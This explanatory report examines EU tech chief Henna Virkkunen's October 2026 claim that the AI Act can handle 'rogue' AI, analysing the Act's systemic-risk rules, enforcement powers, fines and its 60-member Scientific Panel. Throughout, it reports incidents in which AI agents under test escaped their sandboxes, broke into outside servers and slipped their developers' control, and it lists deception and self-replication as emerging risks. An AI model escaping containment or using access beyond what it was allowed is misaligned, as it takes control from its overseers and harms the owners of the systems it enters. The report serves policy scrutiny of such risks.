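# Henna Virkkunen's October 2026 defence of the EU AI Act and its 60-expert Scientific Panel

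## What Virkkunen said on 9 October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act can deal with "rogue" AI systems, meaning those that act outside human control. That summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real outside computer systems during tests. Virkkunen said the Act already covers such models. She also pointed to a panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the officials who enforce the Act and held a special meeting the same day.

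Virkkunen is a Finnish politician. The European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* profile page gives her full title as Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy for the 2024 to 2029 term, and includes digital and frontier technologies in her portfolio. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. These include the part of the AI Act that covers the most capable models, so in October she was defending rules that her own officials apply.

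### The law and its terms

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Its duties vary with the level of risk and take effect in stages, some of which the EU has since postponed. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. The EU did not change the date for the rules on the most capable models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began to enforce the Act, as the Commission had announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

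Those rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can perform many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. For the most capable ones, the Act adds duties about systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. Just before enforcement began, Fortune (2026) reported that the systemic risks the Commission had in mind included loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot reliably stop or correct it.

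An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions of its own, such as running code or using websites. An agent that misjudges its task can gain access to someone else's server, whereas a chatbot's mistake results in a bad answer. The Act has no separate category for agents, and Virkkunen has had to argue more than once that it still covers them.

### Her words and Reuters' words

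The interview is known to the public mostly through paraphrase. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a long version of the story carried by the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News under Reuters' name, quotes no full sentence. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) quotes two sentences from Virkkunen. In one, she called the safety and security of very capable models a hot topic internationally and added, "we in Europe are well equipped for that". In the other, she said, "the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of these models".

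Virkkunen does not use the word "rogue" in either sentence. Reuters paraphrased her as saying that the Act can handle rogue systems, perhaps using the terms of the reporter's question. The paraphrase is fair, given that she called Europe well equipped two months after the first break-ins became news. But "well equipped" is vaguer than "capable of addressing the risks", and the stronger wording is Reuters'.

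The interview contains five claims that one can test:

1. The AI Act covers the whole life cycle of very capable models, so regulators can take up safety and security concerns as the technology advances.
2. Regulators are guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and on how much time an evaluation needs.
3. A scientific panel of 60 experts from universities and institutions informs that process with its recommendations.
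4. The Act is not outdated, because it requires risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring of models.
5. The Commission is already questioning AI companies, Chinese ones among them.

Only the claim about the life cycle is backed by a direct quote from her. The summer's break-ins also challenged this claim the most, because they happened during tests. The Act covers those events if the life cycle includes a company's internal training and testing of a model, but it may not cover some of them if the duties start when the provider launches the model. Five days after the interview, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in a report on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

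Virkkunen's comments on guidance and the panel described work in progress. Reuters reported that the experts' recommendations "would" inform the process, so this cannot yet be counted as a result. Companies had already been questioned, and Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing their replies. These could lead to investigations and to fines that Reuters put at up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

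Virkkunen offered an argument only in response to some technology companies' claim that the technology had overtaken the rules. She said lawmakers had expected the technology to change and had therefore written standing procedures into the Act. This is a good argument about drafting, because a duty to assess risks applies even to capabilities that nobody had in mind in 2024, whereas a list of banned capabilities would have needed amending by now. It does not address whether anyone can assess those risks well, and Virkkunen conceded to Reuters that more capable models were creating new risks that regulators had to watch closely.

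### What she had said before

Virkkunen had been making versions of this case since the spring. In April she said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, and also through its transparency rules for generative AI, according to Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026), written for the news service MLex. The AI Office was then still working out what new risks agents brought. In June, at the technology conference Web Summit Rio, she argued that the Act needs no update for agents because it is technology-neutral, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The June statement is compatible with the April one, but it is bolder and less hedged. Axios also noted the worry that the law could fall behind what agents can do.

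In July, less than a month before enforcement was due to begin, Virkkunen called the AI Act "the world's strongest framework" against the risks of advanced AI in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. She said companies had to evaluate advanced models, and assess the measures against their risks, before placing them on the EU market, and she called testing before release key to reducing risk. She also announced a call to build up the EU's own capacity to evaluate AI, with the aim of having it in operation by 2027. The EU would therefore be able to enforce the duty on companies some time before it had the expertise she wanted for checking their work.

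She had also said, in a reply reported by Agence Europe, that until August companies could choose whether to cooperate. From then on, they would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

Her tone changed after the incidents. On 25 August she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU counts the loss of human control over AI among the most serious security risks. According to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026), she added, "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," but said lawmakers had taken the risk into account and had to keep doing so. She stressed that assessment and monitoring must continue after a model enters the market.

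The July and August statements together suggest that when she spoke of the whole life cycle in October, she meant evaluation before launch and monitoring after it. Neither quite describes an agent that breaks into another company's systems while its developer is still testing it.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had "everything in place". Yet the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, appears to have been asking for more, judging by the title of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), published on 16 September. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.) Pacing concerns how fast companies build stronger models. The procedures that Virkkunen lists in defence of the Act cover what companies must do to make a given model safe, and a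 company can follow all of them while developing as fast as it likes.

By early October the EU was again insisting that the Act was powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said on a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing developments, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. His criticism concerns the people and working methods behind the law rather than its text, and Virkkunen's defence is weakest there.

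She came close to admitting as much in another interview that week, with European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies. InternetUA published a Ukrainian version on 10 October as *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). Virkkunen warned of very serious incidents if safeguards were missing, and said global competition created a risk that companies would launch products without enough testing. She referred to agents that had left their "sandboxes", the closed test environments meant to contain them, and to developers who had lost control of their own systems. She said some models had become so powerful that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that proper testing took highly qualified people, experience and time. She saw the current risks mainly in cybersecurity, and considered biological weapons and use by terrorists graver possibilities for later.

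This is a noticeably more pessimistic account than the one she gave Reuters at almost the same time. The two are consistent, since a law can impose the right duties even as they become harder to fulfil. But her answer to the charge that the Act is outdated relies on risk assessment, which she told European Newsroom was getting harder. In Dublin on 14 October, where she was due to give a keynote at an AI summit previewed in Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe's AI ambitions*, she put the responsibility back on companies. According to Cyprus News Agency's *Η ΕΕ εκφράζει ανησυχία για έναν αγώνα δρόμου στον τομέα της ΤΝ* (2026), she said they must keep control of their systems even though relentless competition pushes them to relax their efforts.

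### The search for international rules

Virkkunen also called for rules beyond the EU throughout the year. In February she endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi on the EU's behalf, which the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented as a step towards stronger global governance of AI. The matter became more pressing in June, when Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, showing that decisions in Washington can determine which models Europeans can use. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported Virkkunen's response that Europe was no security risk and that powerful AI models were "a shared global challenge".

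Finland and Norway made the most concrete proposal. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal with three demands, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). First, companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. Second, governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Third, UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

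Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, von der Leyen for the Commission and the rest from 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed by the next day, but that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. These absentees included the two countries that, by Virkkunen's own account to Reuters, build the most capable models.

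At the RAID conference, shortly before the Reuters interview, Virkkunen pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security and mentioned talks in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In comments to European Newsroom, she also mentioned the G20, the wider group of major economies, and predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would return to the question fairly soon. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), in its statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* at the UN's dialogue on the subject, spoke of considerable societal risks, such as harm to children, and called for decisive international action.

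The effort has since continued with some different participants. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a further text in Paris with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and named loss of control among the risks it should address. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) does not list the Commission as a signatory, though the list remains open. Later that month, after the Democrats had won both houses of the US Congress, the EU renewed its push in the hope that a weaker Donald Trump would make a deal more likely. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen again named the G7, the G20 and the UN, and warned that incidents of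 this kind are often international and likely to recur.

### The American objection

The US government objects that rules made in advance slow down new technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, launched the "Carolina Principles" on 1 September at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and urged the other governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Elon Musk told the same meeting that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal", as Axios' *EU tech chief* reported. President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax".

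In one of her two answers, Virkkunen argued at the RAID conference that innovation-friendly regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. This argument is hard to weigh because it does not really address Musk's complaint. Rules could make customers more willing to use AI while also slowing the developers who build it.

In Chapel Hill she argued instead that the US is ending up with similar safeguards anyway, through court cases and hundreds of state laws. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (2026) checked this against the week's news and largely accepted it. The main American example was a settlement with 51 attorneys general, worth $12.19 billion over ten years, in which Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. The settlement shows some convergence, but it has little bearing on agents that break out of a test environment.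 Courts also tend to act after the damage is done, which is too late for the dangers Virkkunen worries about.

A better parallel is the American framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which can give government officials access for up to 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model this way. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU was working on its own blueprint for testing before deployment and discussing it with G7 partners. Both sides now want someone to review models before release. They differ in that the American review is voluntary and the White House does not plan to publish its framework.

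### Whether the two positions fit together

Calling Europe well equipped is mostly consistent with pressing for worldwide rules in the same week, because the AI Act's reach is limited. The Act gives the EU power over companies that want to sell in Europe, but much less over a model that a company develops, tests and uses elsewhere. An agent that escapes from a test in one country can break into a server in another, and Virkkunen herself remarked that such incidents are often international. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal also asks for mandatory testing before deployment, which the Act already requires according to Virkkunen's July account, so on that point the EU is asking other countries to adopt a rule it already has.

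There is also an economic motive for an international agreement. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, whose reporting Uuk also summarises, found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, given what it might cost Europe if other countries did not follow. An agreement would lower that cost. The finding is slightly at odds with the claim that the Act needs no updating, because the commissioners would have no such decision to make if they were sure the current rules were enough.

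The two positions are consistent if Virkkunen meant only, in her remarks to Reuters, that the Act gives the EU usable powers over dangerous models that companies offer in Europe. If she meant that the Act by itself can deal with rogue AI, her case for international rules weakens that claim, because she bases it on incidents that the Act did not prevent. However, the best known of them, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, took place in July, before the AI Office had its powers.

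## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Virkkunen's claim that the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of very capable models rests on a small part of the law. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models carry systemic risk. Articles 53 to 55 set out what providers of general-purpose models must do, and Articles 91 to 93 and 101 give the Commission its powers over those providers.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

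The Act defines general-purpose models loosely, by their generality and the range of tasks they can perform. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), one sign of such a model under the Commission's guidelines is that its developer used at least 10²³ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total is the usual measure of the computation used to train a model.

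A general-purpose model carries systemic risk under Article 51 if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This is the rule as it appears on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which includes amendments up to July 2026. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the law, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve.

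Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. That is a hundred times the threshold the guidelines set for counting as a general-purpose model.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations must therefore notify the Commission long before the model is finished. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject its arguments if they are insufficient.

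The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* first lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models also mention capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Access to tools is the criterion most relevant to the events of the summer.

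A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months, but only with new reasons. If the request is refused, the provider can ask again six months later. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### Whether a compute threshold still fits

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computation was used to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

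The statement does not show that the EU's threshold has failed. The threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of Anthropic's figure, so all of those models could be above it. But McCandlish gave no lower bound, and "far less" than 10²⁶ could put some of them near or below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the claim is about most models, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The threshold probably still covers the models that worry regulators most.

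The presumption applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so it may not cover models as capable as today's for long. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a developer who needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. An equally capable model would then no longer exceed the threshold.

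The lawmakers expected this. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for adjusting the threshold over time to reflect better algorithms and hardware (text as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the text was still 10²⁵.

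It is unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. The same capability now takes less computation, which is a reason to lower it. But the Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, and as those improve, a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations may fall well behind them, which is a reason to raise it. These reasons conflict because the Act defines capability relative to the most advanced models, while much of the danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with others. A model that can break into a hospital's network does not become harmless when a better one appears, although the hospital's defences may improve in the meantime.

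backslashN's own worry concerned proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Such agreements would have little to fall back on if small clusters were enough. The AI Act is less exposed, since computation only creates a presumption, and a model with high-impact capabilities falls under the rules however little computation it took. What changes at 10²⁵ is who has to make the case. Above the line, the provider must show that its model presents no systemic risk. Below it, if the provider stays silent, the Commission has to find the model and establish what it can do. A threshold that is too high would therefore shift work from the companies to the AI Office.

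The companies have been discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on it. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Total training computation at least includes that stage, and a company can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Commission would do best to keep computation as an early trigger for notification and to rely more on designation and benchmarks for models that fall below the threshold.

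### What providers must do

Article 53 places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model carries systemic risk. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honouring rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template.

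Open-source providers, who release their models and parameters freely, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

These duties are mostly about paperwork, and none of them would stop an agent from breaking out of a test. The relevant obligations are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk and adds four more duties:

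1. *Evaluation.* The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
2. *Risk assessment and mitigation.* The provider must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The article covers risks that stem from the development of the model, from placing it on the market or from its use.
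3. *Incident reporting.* The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
4. *Cybersecurity.* The provider must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on to an adequate level.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks is the best textual support for Virkkunen's life-cycle claim, because it refers to development as well as to launch and use. The cybersecurity duty is mostly irrelevant to the break-ins because it protects the model itself, for instance from thieves who want to copy it. Protecting other people's computers from the model falls under risk mitigation.

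Article 55 requires the provider to look for and reduce risks, such as a model entering a stranger's server, but does not prohibit the outcome itself. A company could therefore do everything the article requires and still have an incident. To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that the testing fell short of the state of the art or that the mitigation was inadequate. This is harder because the leading developers do much to set the state of the art themselves.

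### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice of July 2025 makes these broad duties more concrete. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It commits signatories to steps such as writing a safety framework and preparing a report on each model for the AI Office.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Articles 53 and 55 allow a provider to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, which gives providers another reason to sign. Under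 these articles, the Code offers less protection than a harmonised standard would, because only compliance with a standard creates a legal presumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers.

According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the general-purpose AI code of practice. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

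Meta's refusal to sign the Code means more work for both sides, because Meta has to justify its own methods and the AI Office has to judge them without a common template. A signature is weak evidence that a company has its models under control, since three of the four companies whose models broke into outside systems in the summer had signed. The Code may still have prevented other incidents or made these ones easier to investigate.

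### A year of duties without powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

During the first year, the AI Office collected information from providers and held technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed with companies how to handle systemic risks better. The Commission's Q&A page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue past August and perhaps intensify. The Commission's new formal powers are for cases that the dialogues do not resolve.

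Dialogue is a reasonable way to supervise a handful of companies that know far more about their models than any regulator does. But it makes outside scrutiny difficult because it produces no public decision to examine or challenge. Before August, researchers and civil-society organisations sent von der Leyen and Virkkunen a letter urging them to use the new tools with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

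### The enforcement ladder

The Commission's formal powers become more severe step by step:

1. *Request for information* (Article 91). The Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request has to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. *Evaluation of the model* (Article 92). The AI Office can examine the model itself after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so when the information from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and require access to the model, including its source code.
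3. *Measures* (Article 93). The Commission can request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can also request measures to reduce that risk.
4. *Restriction, withdrawal or recall* (also Article 93). The Commission can request that a provider limit the model's availability on the EU market or remove it altogether.
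5. *Fine* (Article 101). The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a measure.

The Commission makes "requests" under Article 93, but the threat of a fine makes them orders in practice. The Commission also does not have to follow the steps in order. It can go straight to a fine if a provider gives a false answer at the first step or breaches the duties themselves. At several points the AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. During the dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can then make that promise binding and close the matter.

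Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a company tests a dangerous model badly, the Commission apparently cannot use this power to make it test properly. It would have to carry out its own evaluation and find serious grounds for concern before it could request mitigation. It could also fine the company for the breach or restrict the model without an earlier evaluation. The gap need not prevent enforcement, but it makes the mildest remedy slower to reach for a safety failure than for missing paperwork.

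The detailed rules for evaluations and fines, which came into force on 10 August 2026, are stronger than the Act's brief wording suggests. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, reproduced as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators interact with the model. This access can include every level that the provider gives its own employees, and can go further. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

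The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm, for example to health or safety. The Commission could block a model from the market after a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This power partly answers the complaint that the procedure is too slow for fast-moving systems. However, a provider might challenge it in court, arguing that a temporary ban goes beyond the procedural arrangements that Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt.

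Market powers are of limited use against an agent that has escaped human control, because withdrawing a model ends its supply to customers in the EU but does not switch it off in its developer's own data centre, where an agent under test would be running. Soares reported that American lawmakers have proposed a more direct remedy, a "kill switch" with which developers could suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks. The Commission could perhaps demand something similar as a mitigation measure under Article 93, but the article does not mention shutdown.

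### The size of the fine

Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling of 7% of turnover that Reuters gave, in the version carried by Dunya News, does not apply to these duties.

The 7% figure comes from Article 99, which sets a maximum fine of 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine such practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images. A model developer could in principle face this higher limit if one of its products did any of these things. But the requests that Reuters described concerned safety, security, transparency and copyright, where the limit for a provider's failings is 3%. Sorena's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Enforcement*,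 compares the two penalty regimes.

For example, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the preceding year would face a maximum fine of €600 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. The 7% figure Reuters gave would put the maximum at €1.4 billion, which is €800 million too high.

The fixed amount of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover. Basing the 3% on the preceding year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If the hypothetical provider had doubled its turnover from €10 billion to €20 billion, a fine imposed during the €20 billion year could be at most €300 million.

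These are maximums, and the actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission has five years from the conduct to fine the provider, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

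Politics may partly determine whether the Commission imposes fines near the maximum. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. Most of the leading providers are American. The organisations that wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on using penalties where appropriate. A large company may worry more about having its model withdrawn from the European market than about a fine, because it would keep losing sales there, whereas a fine is a one-off cost.

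### Whether the Act is out of date

Reuters did not name the technology companies that call the Act outdated or give their reasons, so readers have to judge the complaint by the strongest case that the Act's text supports. The fixed compute threshold is part of that case, and the rest concerns agents. In May 2026, the site that published Soares' article ran an opinion piece titled *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, and the law makes it easy to infer the worry behind that title.

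Articles 53 and 55 place duties on the provider of a model, but much of an agent's danger comes from the tools, permissions and instructions that a company combines with the model. The compute threshold also counts only the computation used in training, so a company can make agents more powerful by running them for longer or in greater numbers without getting any closer to the threshold.

The Commission replies, as Virkkunen did in June, that the Act is technology-neutral. The wording partly supports this. Although the Act dates from 2024, its definition of an AI system describes agents fairly well, since it includes "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model, including its use as an agent. The criteria for designation include access to tools and scalability, so the Commission can consider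 features that a count of training operations misses. When enforcement began in August, the Commission said that general-purpose models can be used in AI agents and that the rules address risks from AI acting outside human control.

That reply works best where one company builds both the model and the agent, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, because the company knows what tools it is adding and can test the two together. It works less well when a company builds an agent on another company's model. The model's provider must give the agent's builder information under Article 53, and must consider foreseeable risks at EU level, but it may know little about the permissions the builder grants. The builder has no duties under Article 55 unless it counts as the provider of a systemic-risk model itself. It falls under the rules for AI systems, whose strictest requirements apply only to high-risk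 uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. An agent that writes software or manages servers does not obviously fit that category.

The Commission's position also carries some legal uncertainty. Its guidelines on general-purpose models set out the interpretation it will use for enforcement, but they are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ*. The Commission's view that the Act covers agents is persuasive given the text, but a provider facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge that view.

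A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed most of the Act's high-risk rules. These were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to a European Commission document from before the change. The amendments moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months respectively. The Commission justified its proposal by citing implementation problems raised in consultations during 2025.

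The delay does not change the duties of general-purpose model providers, as WSGR Data Advisor confirms, so it does not contradict Virkkunen's claim about the most capable models. But it does affect agents that other companies build for high-risk uses, because the main rules for such systems will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the EU depends even more on the companies that supply the underlying models.

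The Omnibus also gives some support to Virkkunen's argument that open-ended duties stay current longer than lists. The Act's list of prohibited practices needed an addition within about two years to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026. By contrast, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks needed no amendment to cover break-ins by agents. The criticism that the Act is outdated is therefore weak when applied to what Article 55 covers, but stronger when applied to the compute threshold and the gap around companies that build agents on other companies' models.

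The Act's wording is technology-neutral, but that does not settle when its duties begin. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents that caused alarm in the summer were still being tested when they broke out.

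## The Scientific Panel of 60 experts

Enforcing the duties in Article 55 involves technical questions, such as whether a company's tests match the state of the art, so Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists to help officials answer them. Virkkunen was referring to this panel when she told Reuters that 60 experts from universities and institutions would inform the Commission's work.

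artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer, counts the panel among the Act's three advisory bodies. The others are the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, civil society and academia. The panel works mainly on general-purpose models. It alerts the AI Office to systemic risks, helps to develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods, and advises on which models carry systemic risk. National authorities that supervise AI products can ask for its help too, though the AI Office first decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92.

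The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's working rules. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms and cannot send a deputy. They must sign a declaration of confidentiality and follow the EU's rules on classified information. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat.

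The Commission can appoint a rapporteur to lead each task, and two contributors, after consulting the panel's chair. Only rapporteurs and contributors are paid, and only for work the AI Office has requested. Other members can claim travel costs and sometimes subsistence. The panel may also start work on its own initiative, but that work is unpaid. Members would therefore have to use their spare time to prepare an unrequested warning, which may be the most valuable thing the panel can offer.

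### From the call to the appointment

The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 with the press release *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It wanted 60 members, the most the regulation allows. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and independence from AI providers.

They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The fields included evaluating models, measuring training computation, cyber offence and protecting models from theft. One covered "emergent" systemic risks, such as deceptive behaviour, containment failures, self-replication and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

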